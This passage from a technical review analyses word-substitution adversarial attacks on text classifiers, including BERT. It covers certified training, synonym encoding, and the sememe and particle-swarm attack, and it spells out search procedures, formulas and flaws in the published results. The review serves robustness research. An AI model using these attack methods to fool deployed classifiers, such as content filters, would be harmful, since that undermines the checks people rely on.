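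| Victim model | Normal training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The bag-of-words models combine word vectors without regard to order, the CNN processes short runs of words, and the attention model compares the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis.

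The models misclassify some of the test texts without any attack, so these accuracies don't convert directly into attack success rates. The normally trained CNN labels 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, and the attack succeeded on roughly nine in ten of those. The certified CNN labels 81% correctly, and the attack succeeded on about 7% of those. For the SNLI bag-of-words model, the attack's success rate was about 51% with normal training and 5% with certified training.

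Data augmentation came close to certified training on SNLI, where the hypotheses are short and have few possible altered versions, but not on IMDB. Jia and colleagues tried up to 64 altered versions per review and still couldn't reach high accuracy under attack. They couldn't train on the attack's own output because the search was too slow to run at every training step. It took over three hours for 1,000 reviews, compared with five seconds to compute certificates for the same reviews. At that speed, a single pass through the 25,000 training reviews would have taken the search more than three days.

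Certified training changed the kind of mistake the attack could cause. Against the normally trained CNN, the attack sometimes needed only one or two substitutions, such as "found" to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than", but it often had to combine many. One review took 15 changes, including "very cheesy" to "supremely dorky". Against the certified CNN, the attack succeeded only when changing a couple of words was enough. Most of these successes were on texts that the model had classified with low confidence before the attack. It had given the correct label more than 70% confidence in only 14% of them, compared with 92% for the normally trained CNN.

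The protection lowers accuracy on ordinary texts by eight points for the IMDB CNN and four for the SNLI bag-of-words model. A model can also earn certificates unhelpfully, by relying on words the attacker is not allowed to change. To counter this incentive, Jia and colleagues deleted from the reviews every word outside the vocabulary of the counter-fitted embeddings. But 24,389 words inside the vocabulary, nearly half of the total, have no neighbours either, and a model could still rely on those.

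The method also works poorly for large networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) gives no result for interval bounds on BERT, because the ranges widen exponentially with the number of layers and become useless. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews, 7.2 points more than the next best method it tested.

### The improved genetic algorithm

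Wang and colleagues developed an improved genetic algorithm as a harder test for their own defense. It appears in the early versions of their paper, then titled *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*. It keeps the general loop of the 2018 algorithm but changes most of the parts.

| | Attack of 2018 | Improved genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First population | 60 copies, each with one randomly drawn word changed | one copy for each word of the text, with that word changed |
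| Choice of substitute | highest probability of the target label | lowest probability of the correct label |
| Language-model check | yes | no |
| Changing a changed word again | possible under the published rules, blocked in later library versions | yes, up to five times per position |
| Crossover | each word from either parent at random | one random cut, with the first part from one parent and the rest from the other |
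| Choice of parents | in proportion to fitness | at random, with no weighting in the published pseudocode |

The new first population covers every position, and its size depends on the length of the text.

The two 2019 papers contradict each other about whether the 2018 attack can change the same word more than once. Jia and colleagues criticise the attack for allowing this, while Wang and colleagues present it as a feature the attack lacks. The 2018 paper's description of the attack supports Jia and colleagues.

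Wang and colleagues let the attack change the same position twice so that the search doesn't get stuck. The best substitute for "dull" may be "boring" in the original review but "tedious" once other words have changed, and an attack that locks each position after one swap can't correct its early choice. Crossover only partly solves this problem, since it may restore the original word and allow the attack to replace it again.

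An attack could gain this benefit without drift by revising its choices freely but taking every substitute from the neighbours of the original word. The published mutation rule, however, appears to start from the word currently in place. If so, five changes can lead well past the distance at which antonyms lie. Wang and colleagues would then allow the drift that Jia and colleagues took care to rule out, with fewer checks on the resulting substitutes because there is no language model.

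The stated reason for the new crossover is that it resembles biological reproduction more closely. Its single cut is better than uniform crossover at preserving combinations of nearby swaps but much worse at creating them. Suppose two useful swaps sit five words apart in a 100-word review, one in each parent. Uniform crossover combines them in 25% of children. A single cut combines them in only 2.5%, because the cut has to fall between the two words and the parents have to be in the right order. If one parent already has both swaps, the child keeps both 47.5% of the time with a single cut, compared with 25% under uniform crossover.

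On Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions classified into ten topics, the improved attack reduced accuracy more than the 2018 attack did on all three undefended networks. It lowered a CNN's accuracy to 8.9%, compared with 13.7% for the 2018 attack. The figures were 10.5% and 15.8% for an LSTM, and 12.4% and 13.0% for a bidirectional LSTM. The improved attack also needed fewer changes on most models. For the CNN trained on IMDB, for example, it changed 6.4% of the words instead of 9.3%.

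These gains can't be credited to the search alone, because dropping the language model and allowing repeated changes both enlarge the search space. Wang and colleagues did not report a comparison with the same substitute sets.

Thirty-five volunteers labelled 700 reviews, 100 of them unaltered and 600 altered by one of the two attacks. They labelled 93.7% of the unaltered reviews correctly, a baseline that the 2018 study lacked. They did slightly better on texts from the improved attack than on those from the old one. This is some evidence that whole reviews kept their sentiment, but some substitutions still changed the meaning of individual phrases. In one example, "a warm and enjoyable experience" became "a lukewarm and agreeable experience", and the LSTM's prediction changed from positive to negative. Most readers would still call the review positive because it begins "I enjoyed this film",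 but "lukewarm" is a poor synonym for "warm" in a film review.

### Synonym encoding

Wang and colleagues tested a defense that places an encoder in front of the classifier. The encoder replaces each word with one shared representative of its synonym group. If "film", "movie" and "picture" all become "film", swapping one for another can't affect the output.

To form the groups, the procedure goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest. A word's neighbours are the ten nearest words within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. A word without a code takes the code of its closest coded neighbour, or becomes a code itself if no neighbour has one. Any neighbours that still lack a code then get the same code. The classifier trains on the encoded texts as usual, and its design doesn't change.

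Jia and colleagues had rejected a similar idea because it would merge "good" with "bad". The encoder limits this problem by never joining two groups once their words have codes, but neighbouring words can then end up in different groups. Suppose "decent" is encoded as "good" and "passable" as "okay". If "decent" and "passable" are neighbours, an attacker may replace "decent" with "passable", which changes the encoded text from "good" to "okay". Larger groups would separate fewer neighbours but would treat unrelated words alike. Another defense, SAFER, links many unrelated words in this way, and according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, it gains some robustness but its accuracy on ordinary texts falls from 96% to 82%.

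Against an IMDB CNN, the improved genetic attack reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 0.9% without the encoder and from 86.8% to 65.1% with it. Wang and colleagues attacked 200 correctly labelled reviews for each model, and the accuracies are consistent with 198 successful attacks without the encoder and 50 with it. The encoder blocked about three-quarters of the attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than two points. Unlike a certificate, the share of attacks blocked depends on the attack used.

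The borders between groups may also explain why the 2018 attack changed fewer words than the improved one on encoded IMDB models (4.3% compared with 6.3% for the CNN). Wang and colleagues suggest that the older attack often leaves a word unchanged because most first replacements bring no benefit. Swapping a word for another in the same group has no effect on the model's output. An attack that makes the swap anyway, and can change the word again, may cross a border on the second swap.

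### When the attack fails

Wang and colleagues also tested defended models on old adversarial texts, and the results show how much this can overstate a defense's strength. The texts that had reduced the undefended Yahoo! Answers CNN to 8.9% accuracy left a CNN with the encoder at 56.5% and one with adversarial training at 53.7%, so the two defenses looked almost equally good. But when the attack was run anew against adversarially trained models, their accuracy on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers was less than five points above that of undefended ones.

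Even a fresh search gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Jia and colleagues' experiments show how loose that bound might be. Their certified IMDB CNN withstood the genetic attack on 750 of 1,000 reviews, and 742 of those have certificates, so a perfect search of the same space could have fooled the model on at most eight more. The CNN trained with data augmentation withstood the attack on 352 reviews, but only three of those have certificates. For the other 349, nobody knows whether the model is robust or the search was too weak.

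The close match on the certified model is weak evidence that the search works well on other models. The certified model had hardly any errors that required many simultaneous swaps, so its errors were easy to find. Errors requiring many swaps were still common on the augmented model, and a search of 40 generations is most likely to miss those.

The same model can have much lower accuracy under a different attack. In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, a CNN trained with one variant of the paper's defense classified 80.6% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to 75.1% under a genetic attack with the language-model check of Jia and colleagues, and to 61.6% under PWWS, a greedy attack that keeps no population and replaces the most influential words first. Testing with the genetic attack alone would have shown a loss of 5.5 points instead of 19. Some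 of the 13.5-point difference between the attacks may come from the substitute sets, since the paper mentions the language-model check only for the genetic attack.

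## How the sememe and particle swarm attack works

The 2018 attack and its two revisions looked for near-synonyms in word embeddings and searched with a genetic algorithm. Zang and colleagues replaced both parts. Their attack takes substitutes from HowNet, a dictionary that describes word senses with basic units of meaning called sememes. The attack then searches the resulting texts with particle swarm optimization, which moves every altered text towards the best ones found so far.

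### Substitutes from HowNet

A sememe is a minimal unit of meaning, and linguists who use the concept treat a word's meaning as a combination of sememes. HowNet annotates more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes. It annotates each sense separately, so a word with several meanings has several sets of sememes.

Zang and colleagues' attack may replace "film" with "movie" if the words have the same part of speech and HowNet gives a sense of one exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. The attack changes only content words, which are mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Because the sememes must match exactly, there is no distance limit to set. The attack doesn't use a language model, so it doesn't check whether a substitute fits the words around it. In one published example, it changed "full of dread" to "ample of dread", which is ungrammatical because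 "ample", though an adjective like "full", can't take "of".

Dictionaries list words in their basic forms, so the attack reduces each word to that form before looking for matches, then puts the substitute in the original word's grammatical form. This is probably how "one of the worst films" became "one of the seediest films". The attack would have reduced "worst" to "bad", replaced "bad" with "seedy", and made "seedy" superlative. The procedure can make mistakes, as when it changed "best" to "bestest" in "the best Oliver Stone flick".

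To compare HowNet with other sources of substitutes, Zang and colleagues list the replacements each gives for "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped". WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms, gives none. Alzantot and colleagues' method produces "tart", "pizza", "apple", "cake", "cheesecake" and "shoemaker", the last probably because "cobbler" can mean a fruit pie or a person who mends shoes. HowNet gives 63 words, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cream", "cake", "pizza", "chocolate" and "break", which looks like a misprint for "bread".

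Zang and colleagues argue that sememes avoid a weakness of embeddings, which often suggest words related to the original but different in meaning. The pie example doesn't support this very well, because cheese and ham have little in common with pie except that people eat them. HowNet's annotation evidently doesn't distinguish the three.

How much a change in meaning matters depends on the task. A film review snippet about a broken cheese dish expresses the same opinion as one about a broken pie dish. But in natural language inference, the premise "A woman is slicing a pie" entails the hypothesis "A woman is cutting a pie". If "ham" replaces "pie" in the hypothesis, the premise no longer entails it, so a victim model that changes its answer is correct.

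Words with several senses cause a different problem, because the rule requires only that one sense of each word match, and that may not be the sense used in the text. One reviewer wrote that "the only bright spots" in a bad film came from an actress, and the attack changed the phrase to "the only shimmering spots". "Shimmering" is close to "bright" when it describes light, but the reviewer used "bright" to mean good.

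Using sememes gives the attack more substitutes to choose from, partly because HowNet covers words for which WordNet has no synonyms. Zang and colleagues give proper nouns as an example, but the gain there is doubtful because a different name usually refers to a different person or place.

The attack also avoids the drift that Jia and colleagues found in the 2018 attack, because it always takes the substitutes at each position from the original word's set. TextAttack's version avoids drift by not letting a mutation change a word that has already changed.

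### Particle swarm optimization with numbers

Russell Eberhart and James Kennedy introduced particle swarm optimization in 1995, modeling it on flocks of birds. They designed it for problems in which each solution is a list of numbers, such as the dimensions of a machine part, and a formula or simulation scores each one.

The algorithm starts with a group of random solutions, called particles. Each particle has a position, which is its current list of numbers, and a velocity, which is a list of the same length that says how far each number will move in the next step. The algorithm also stores the best position that each particle has reached so far, its individual best, and the best position that any particle has reached, the global best. In every iteration it updates each number d of each particle as follows:

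v_d ← ω·v_d + c₁·r₁·(p_d − x_d) + c₂·r₂·(g_d − x_d)

x_d ← x_d + v_d

In this equation, x is the particle's position, v its velocity, p its individual best position and g the global best position. The inertia weight ω sets how much of the old velocity remains. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull towards p and g, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers, usually between 0 and 1, drawn again for each update.

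In a one-dimensional example, a particle is at 2 with a velocity of 1, its individual best is 3 and the global best is 6. With ω = 0.5, c₁ = c₂ = 2, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.25, the new velocity is 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5, and the particle moves to 5.5. If r₂ had been 0.5, the velocity would have been 5.5 and the particle would have overshot the global best, landing on 7.5. Overshooting is useful because it takes particles to positions that none of them has visited.

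Zang and colleagues chose particle swarm optimization partly because earlier work had found it more efficient than a genetic algorithm. The comparison they cite comes from a conference on aerospace structures, so it is weak evidence about word substitution. The formulas also use the difference p_d − x_d to get a direction and a distance, but subtracting one word from another, such as "dull" from "boring", gives neither.

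### Particle swarm optimization with words

In the attack, a position is a whole text, and each of its dimensions is one word.

| Part of the method | With numbers | In the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Position | a list of numbers | an altered text |
| One dimension | one number | the word at one place in the text |
| Score | the quality of the solution | the probability of the target label |
| Velocity | how far each number moves | how likely each word is to change |
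| Individual best | the particle's best position so far | the fittest text this particle has been |
| Global best | the swarm's best position so far | the fittest text found by any particle |

Like the genetic attack, the swarm attack starts with 60 copies of the original text, each with one random word changed. The classical method starts from random positions, which here would replace most of the words at once. Each word of each copy also gets a random starting velocity between −V_max and V_max, where V_max is 1. The attack stops as soon as the victim model gives any of the current texts the target label. TextAttack's version accepts any wrong label by default.

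If no text has succeeded, the attack updates the velocities. It replaces the subtraction with a test of whether two words are the same:

v_d ← ω·v_d + (1 − ω)·[I(p_d, x_d) + I(g_d, x_d)]

According to the published formula, I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ.

A velocity can't be added to a word, so the attack uses the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−v)), to convert it into the probability that the particle copies the word at that position from a best-known text. A velocity of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and starting velocities between −1 and 1 give probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73.

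Each particle then has two chances to move. With probability P_i, it moves towards its individual best, and each word is either copied from that best or kept. Whether or not it made that move, it then moves towards the global best in the same way with probability P_g. Each word's chance of being copied depends only on that word's own velocity. The later attack LEAP changes this rule, according to TextAttack's notes.

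These moves resemble the crossover of a genetic algorithm. If every word had a copying chance of 0.5, a move would be exactly the uniform crossover of Alzantot and colleagues, with a best-known text as one of the parents. The main differences are that the swarm keeps all 60 particles from one iteration to the next, while a genetic algorithm replaces almost its whole population in every generation, and that each particle can go back to words from its own best version if its latest changes didn't help.

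Movement in this attack is more limited than in classical particle swarm optimization, where a particle moving through a numeric space can overshoot a good position and discover a better one. Here a particle is a text, and it can only keep a word or copy one from a best-known text. Movement can therefore combine existing substitutes in new ways, but only mutation can introduce new ones.

### Mutation

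After the moves, each particle may undergo a mutation, which replaces one word. The probability is

P_m = max(0, 1 − k × modification rate),

and Zang and colleagues set k to 2. An unaltered text always mutates. A text with a tenth of its words changed mutates with a probability of 0.8, and one with half of them changed never does. The genetic attack of 2018, by contrast, mutates every child.

This rule slows the accumulation of changes but doesn't enforce the limit used in the experiments, where at most 25% of an adversarial text's words may be changed. A text at exactly 25% still mutates half the time, which puts it over the limit. Setting k = 4 would stop mutation at the limit but would also make it rarer at lower modification rates.

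The paper describes the mutation only as the replacement of a random word. TextAttack instead tests every substitute at every position on the victim model, which takes many queries, and keeps the best substitute for each position. It then picks one of these swaps at random, with a probability proportional to the increase in fitness. If the best swaps at three positions would raise the target label's probability by 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, and no other swap would raise it, the attack picks the first with a probability of 50% and each of the others with a probability of 25%.

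When no swap at any position raises a particle's fitness, this version picks a position at random and makes the best swap available there, which usually lowers the fitness. This gives the swarm a way out of local optima that the same library's genetic attack lacks, because the genetic attack rejects such swaps. The temporary loss does little harm because the particle's individual best is still stored.

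### Settings that change during the search

The inertia and the two movement probabilities depend on the iteration t, out of a maximum of T = 20:

ω = (ω_max − ω_min) × (T − t)/T + ω_min

P_i = P_max − (t/T) × (P_max − P_min)

P_g = P_min + (t/T) × (P_max − P_min)

Zang and colleagues set both maximums to 0.8 and both minimums to 0.2. With these values, the inertia always equals P_i, and P_i and P_g always add up to 1.

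Early in the search, a particle moves mostly towards its own best version, so the 60 particles can try different sets of substitutions. At iteration 10, it is equally likely to move towards its own best or the global best. In the last iteration, it has a 20% chance of moving towards its own best and an 80% chance of moving towards the global best. Zang and colleagues wanted the particles to explore widely at first and gather quickly around the best texts at the end.

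They tuned these settings on a validation set, which came from SST according to a passage quoted in TextAttack's documentation. SST is the collection of film-review snippets behind SST-2. Its sentences average 17 words, so the settings may not be best for long IMDB reviews.

### One update, worked through

In this invented example, a classifier correctly labels the following 20-word review as positive, and the attacker wants it labeled negative: "This charming little film tells a simple story with gentle wit and gives its young cast plenty of good lines".

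The search has reached iteration 5 of 20. The inertia is 0.6 × 15/20 + 0.2 = 0.65, the probability of moving towards the individual best is also 0.65, and the probability of moving towards the global best is 0.35. For simplicity, every word of the particle has an old velocity of 0.5.

The particle currently has "plain" for "simple", "juvenile" for "young" and "decent" for "good". Its individual best and the global best contain some other changes. For "charming", which differs from the word in both bests, the published formula gives a new velocity of

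0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × (−1 − 1) = −0.375,

and the sigmoid turns this into a copying chance of 0.41. The table gives the results for the five positions at which at least one of the three texts has a substitute.

| Original | Particle | Individual best | Global best | New velocity | Copying chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | charming | cute | cute | −0.375 | 0.41 |
| simple | plain | plain | plain | 1.025 | 0.74 |
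| gentle | gentle | gentle | mild | 0.325 | 0.58 |
| young | juvenile | young | young | −0.375 | 0.41 |
| good | decent | decent | good | 0.325 | 0.58 |

The attack first draws a random number to decide whether the particle moves towards its individual best. If it does, only "charming" and "juvenile" can change, because the other words are the same in both texts. If the particle then replaces "charming" with "cute" but keeps "juvenile", it has four changed words.

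Suppose the particle then also moves towards the global best, which happens about one time in three. It could copy "mild", "young" or "good". If it copies only "good", the original word replaces the substitute "decent", so copying can reduce the number of changes as well as add to it. The text is now "This cute little film tells a plain story with gentle wit and gives its juvenile cast plenty of good lines", a combination that neither the particle's own best nor the global best contained.

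Three of the 20 words differ from the original, so the modification rate is 0.15 and the mutation probability is 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.70. If the mutation happens and changes "little" to "tiny", four words, or 20%, now differ from the original, which is within the limit. The attack then submits the new text to the victim model. If the model gives "negative" a higher probability than it did for the particle's individual best, the new text replaces that best.

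### A doubtful sign in the velocity formula

The copying chances in this example are the wrong way round. "Plain" has the highest chance, 0.74, but the particle and both best texts already have that word, so copying it has no effect. "Charming" has one of the lowest chances, although both best texts have "cute" in that position.

The cause is the sign of I. Zang and colleagues print it as 1 for equal words and −1 for different ones. With the opposite sign, the new velocity of "charming" would be

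0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × (1 + 1) = 1.025,

and its copying chance would rise from 0.41 to 0.74. Counting both possible moves, "charming" would become "cute" in this iteration with a probability of 61%, compared with 37% under the published sign. A word that matches one best but not the other has the same copying chance either way, because the two terms cancel.

Copying can't take a particle further from the text it copies, so the particles drift towards the best texts even with the published sign. But that sign slows the drift, because while a word differs from both best texts, its velocity approaches −2 and the chance of copying over it falls towards 12%. With the reversed sign, the velocity approaches 2 and the chance rises towards 88%.

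Falling inertia makes the problem worse over time. The table below gives the copying chance for a word that differs from both bests and has an old velocity of 0.5.

| Iteration | Inertia | Published sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The published sign makes particles less likely to copy the words they lack just when they are supposed to gather around the best texts. Reversing the sign produces the effect that Zang and colleagues describe, so the published sign is probably a misprint.

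The older method they based their formula on also suggests this. In 1997, Kennedy and Eberhart adapted particle swarm optimization to strings of zeros and ones, using the sigmoid of the velocity as the probability that a digit becomes 1. If a particle has a 0 where one of the best strings found so far has a 1, the velocity rises and a 1 becomes more likely. If the digits are the same, that string adds nothing to the velocity. A difference therefore always pushes the particle towards the better string.

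Zang and colleagues report no experiment that varies the velocity rule, so their success rates can't show which sign the rule used or how much the sign affects the results.

### The swarm in TextAttack

TextAttack's code has the reversed sign. Its comparison function returns −3 for equal words and 3 for different ones, because the library sets V_max to 3 and uses that value in place of 1. The TextAttack documentation attributes the 3 to the original paper and quotes a supporting passage, but the published settings give V_max as 1. The passage may come from an earlier draft. With V_max at 3, starting velocities between −3 and 3 correspond to copying chances from 0.047 to 0.953, so some words are almost certain to change in a move and others are almost certain to stay.

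The reversed sign would correct the formula if the rest of the code treated the sigmoid as the probability that a particle copies a word from the best-known text. On the library's GitHub page, a user quoted the loop that moves the particles and asked whether two inputs were in the wrong order. The function that performs a move starts from one text and inserts words from another, each with the probability given by the sigmoid. In the quoted loop, it starts from the best-known text and inserts the particle's own words, so the sigmoid is the probability that the particle keeps its word. This cancels the effect of the reversed sign.

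If the rest of the formula is as published, the library's values would give "charming" in the example a velocity of 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 6 = 2.425, which has a sigmoid of 0.92. In the quoted loop, the particle then keeps "charming" in 92% of moves and copies "cute" in 8%. With the inputs in the other order, it would copy "cute" in 92% of moves.

The developers may have changed the loop since. A swarm running the quoted loop would depend mostly on its mutations, which choose swaps by their measured effect on the victim model. It would behave much like 60 separate searches that seldom exchange words, so a good success rate would be weak evidence that moving particles towards the best texts helps.

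## What the sememe and particle swarm experiments found

Zang and colleagues attacked two models, BERT and a BiLSTM, which is an LSTM that reads each text both forwards and backwards. On unaltered texts, BERT was more accurate by less than two percentage points on IMDB (90.8% compared with 89.1%) and by five to seven points on SST-2 and SNLI.

For each dataset, Zang and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts of 10 to 100 words that the victim model had labelled correctly. An attack succeeded if the model gave the target label and no more than 25% of the words had changed. They also removed substitutes outside the vocabulary, presumably so that no attack could succeed by inserting an unknown word.

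The experiments tested nine attacks, combining three sources of substitute words with three search methods. The substitutes came from counter-fitted embeddings with a language-model filter, from WordNet, or from HowNet's sememes. The search was genetic, greedy, or a particle swarm. The nine include two existing attacks, the 2018 genetic attack and PWWS, which uses greedy search and WordNet synonyms. The table compares their success rates, in percent, with those of the full new attack, which combines sememes with particle swarm search.

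| Attack | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, genetic | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| WordNet, greedy | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| Sememes, swarm | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

The full attack succeeded on all 1,000 IMDB reviews against the BiLSTM and on all but 13 against BERT. Its lead over the genetic attack was largest on the shorter texts. On SNLI, it led by 29 points against the BiLSTM and by almost 35 against BERT.

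The genetic attack did worse here than in its own paper, where it succeeded on 97% of IMDB reviews and 70% of SNLI pairs. The victim models and texts were different. Most reviews in the 2018 experiment were probably close to the 100-word maximum, whereas some reviews here may have had as few as 10 words, which would allow only two changes.

BERT's higher accuracy didn't protect it from the full attack, which succeeded more often against BERT than against the BiLSTM on SNLI and nearly as often on the other two datasets. Testing with only the greedy attack would have made BERT look much safer on IMDB, where that attack succeeded 87.2% of the time against the BiLSTM and 73.0% against BERT.

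### Two identical rows

Changing either the substitutes or the search while keeping the other fixed should show what causes the gain. However, one of the nine rows in the preprint's table of success rates is probably a copy of another. The rows for the swarm with embeddings and the genetic algorithm with sememes have the same six figures to a tenth of a point, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Both list 96.9, 78.5 and 50.9 against the BiLSTM, and 93.6, 74.4 and 53.1 against BERT.

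An early draft, *Textual Adversarial Attack as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Yang and colleagues, 2019), helps to identify the wrong row. It reports attacks on a BiLSTM with six of the nine combinations, using film-review sentences from SST, and all six success rates are different.

| Substitutes | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 74.9 | 82.9 |
| WordNet | 73.8 | 82.5 |
| Sememes | 92.6 | 94.6 |

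In the draft, the genetic algorithm with sememes was almost ten points ahead of the swarm with embeddings. In the later text, Zang and colleagues write that sememes consistently did better than the other substitutes, but in the printed row for the genetic algorithm with sememes, they do worse than WordNet under the same search in three of the six columns. So most likely the six figures in that row belong to the swarm with embeddings, and the correct figures for the genetic algorithm with sememes are missing.

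The error seems to affect only the success rates. An appendix to the later version lists different modification rates for the two combinations, such as 7.0% and 5.3% on IMDB with the BiLSTM, so Zang and colleagues evidently ran both experiments.

The printed row overstates the swarm's advantage over the genetic algorithm. With sememes as the substitutes and the BiLSTM as the target, it shows the swarm ahead by 15 points on SST-2 and 22 on SNLI. In the draft, the swarm led by two points with the same substitutes. This does not affect the main claim by Zang and colleagues, in the abstract of the conference paper, that their whole attack succeeds much more often than the baseline attacks, because that comparison uses neither of the identical rows.

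### Substitutes or search

The duplication does not affect seven rows, which allow several comparisons where only one part of the attack changes. The table shows the gain in success rate, in percentage points.

| Change | Kept fixed | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI | BERT, IMDB | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet to sememes | greedy search | 8.0 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
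| WordNet to sememes | swarm | 1.3 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 16.3 |
| Genetic to swarm | WordNet | 3.2 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Greedy to swarm | WordNet | 11.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 23.2 | 16.3 | 9.9 |
| Greedy to swarm | sememes | 4.8 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 18.2 | 16.4 | 12.6 |

Sememes raised the success rate on SST-2 and SNLI by 10 to 16 percentage points with every search method. On IMDB, the gains with particle swarm search were small because it already succeeded on more than 96% of reviews using WordNet.

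The likely reason, as Zang and colleagues suggest, is that sememes supply 11 to 14 substitutes per word, compared with between three and four for the other two sources. If an attack can change at most two of the five replaceable words in a hypothesis, three substitutes per word allow 105 altered versions, while 12 allow 1,500. The larger sets may therefore contain a successful attack on a text even when the smaller sets contain none.

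Replacing the genetic algorithm with the particle swarm made a smaller difference. With WordNet substitutes, the swarm was ahead in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 10.4 points. Chance could explain a 2.5-point gap on 1,000 texts, but it probably doesn't explain the swarm's lead in all six comparisons.

The draft's results on one dataset show roughly how much each change contributed. Replacing the genetic attack's substitutes with sememe-based ones and its search with particle swarm raised success from 74.9% to 94.6%, or 19.7 points. If the substitutes change first, they account for 17.7 of these points and the swarm for 2.0. If the search changes first, the swarm accounts for 8.0 and the substitutes for 11.7. Sememes contributed more in either order, and the swarm added less once there were plenty of substitutes. However, the draft's settings differed from the final paper's. The draft mentions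 no cap on the modification rate, and its V_max was 3, the value that TextAttack uses.

Against BERT, the choice between greedy search and the swarm mattered more than the choice between WordNet and sememes on IMDB and SST-2, but less on SNLI. The genetic algorithm also outperformed greedy search with WordNet substitutes on IMDB, succeeding on 92.9% of reviews, compared with 73.0% for greedy search and 96.2% for the swarm. Greedy search may do worse because BERT's response to a word depends more on the rest of the text, which would make a ranking of words by their individual influence a poor guide to which combinations of swaps work.

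Zang and colleagues also varied the population size and the number of iterations. The swarm beat the genetic algorithm throughout, most clearly when both were small, and they take this as a sign of its efficiency. That argument holds only if an iteration uses the same number of queries in both searches, and they don't report queries. If their mutation step tests every substitute at every position, as TextAttack's does, one iteration of the swarm uses far more queries than one generation of the genetic attack. Measuring the effect of the search requires using equal search spaces and counting queries, as Yoo and colleagues did.

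### Automatic measures of quality

The full attack succeeded more often and usually changed fewer words. On IMDB, it changed an average of 3.7% of the words against both victim models, while the genetic attack changed 9.8% against the BiLSTM and 7.4% against BERT. On the short SNLI hypotheses, all three attacks changed between 11% and 14%.

Zang and colleagues also counted grammatical errors with a checking program and measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts poorly. In IMDB reviews altered to fool the BiLSTM, the full attack increased the number of errors by 1.4% and produced an average perplexity of 89, compared with 5.5% and 124 for the genetic attack. The greedy attack changed slightly fewer words than the full attack on SNLI with BERT (11.60% compared with 11.72%), which is the one exception in their figures to their claim that their attack beat both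 baselines on every automatic measure.

These averages cover only successful attacks, so each attack's average comes from a different set of texts. The full attack also succeeded on texts where the other two failed, and these texts presumably needed more changes. On the texts where all three succeeded, the full attack's lead may be larger than the difference between the averages.

### Validity on SST-2

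Changing a few words can reverse a text's meaning, so Zang and colleagues had people check some of the altered texts. They sampled 200 altered SST-2 texts for each attack and victim model. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each text as positive or negative. Validity, the share of texts whose majority label matched the original label, was 70.5% for the full attack against the BiLSTM and 72.0% against BERT.

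Workers gave unaltered texts their original label 90.0% of the time, so about a third of the apparent failures might have occurred without any attack. The remaining loss of 18 to 20 points is much too large to be due to chance. It is also larger than the loss in the 2018 study, where volunteers' answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. Those volunteers read whole reviews, in which other words can still convey the opinion after a bad substitution.

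The two older attacks had validity rates of 65.5% to 74.5%. Neither differed significantly from the full attack, which had lower validity than the greedy attack on the BiLSTM and the genetic attack on BERT. With 200 texts per attack, a standard two-sided test would need a gap of about nine points for significance, so the experiments could easily have missed smaller real differences. The results provide no evidence that sememe substitutes preserve sentiment better than the 2018 embedding-based substitutes under their original limits.

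The workers also rated how natural each text was, from 1 (machine generated) through 2 (not sure) to 3 (human written). The altered texts averaged between 2.17 and 2.21, and the unaltered ones only 2.30. None of the differences was significant, although some came close. The workers seem to have been unsure even about sentences that people had written, which left little room for an attack to lower the scores.

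One SST-2 example shows how swaps of similar size can differ in validity. A critic complained of a film's "complete and utter lack of tension". The full attack changed "lack" to "dearth", which kept the complaint but switched the BiLSTM or BERT model's prediction to positive. The genetic attack replaced "lack of tension" with "absence of stress", which a reader could take as praise.

### Trading validity for success

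The genetic attack's success rate was lower partly because of its strict limits on substitutes. Zang and colleagues loosened all three limits, letting the attack consider 20 neighbours per word instead of 8, accept a distance of up to 1.0 instead of 0.5, and keep the language model's top 10 candidates instead of its top 4.

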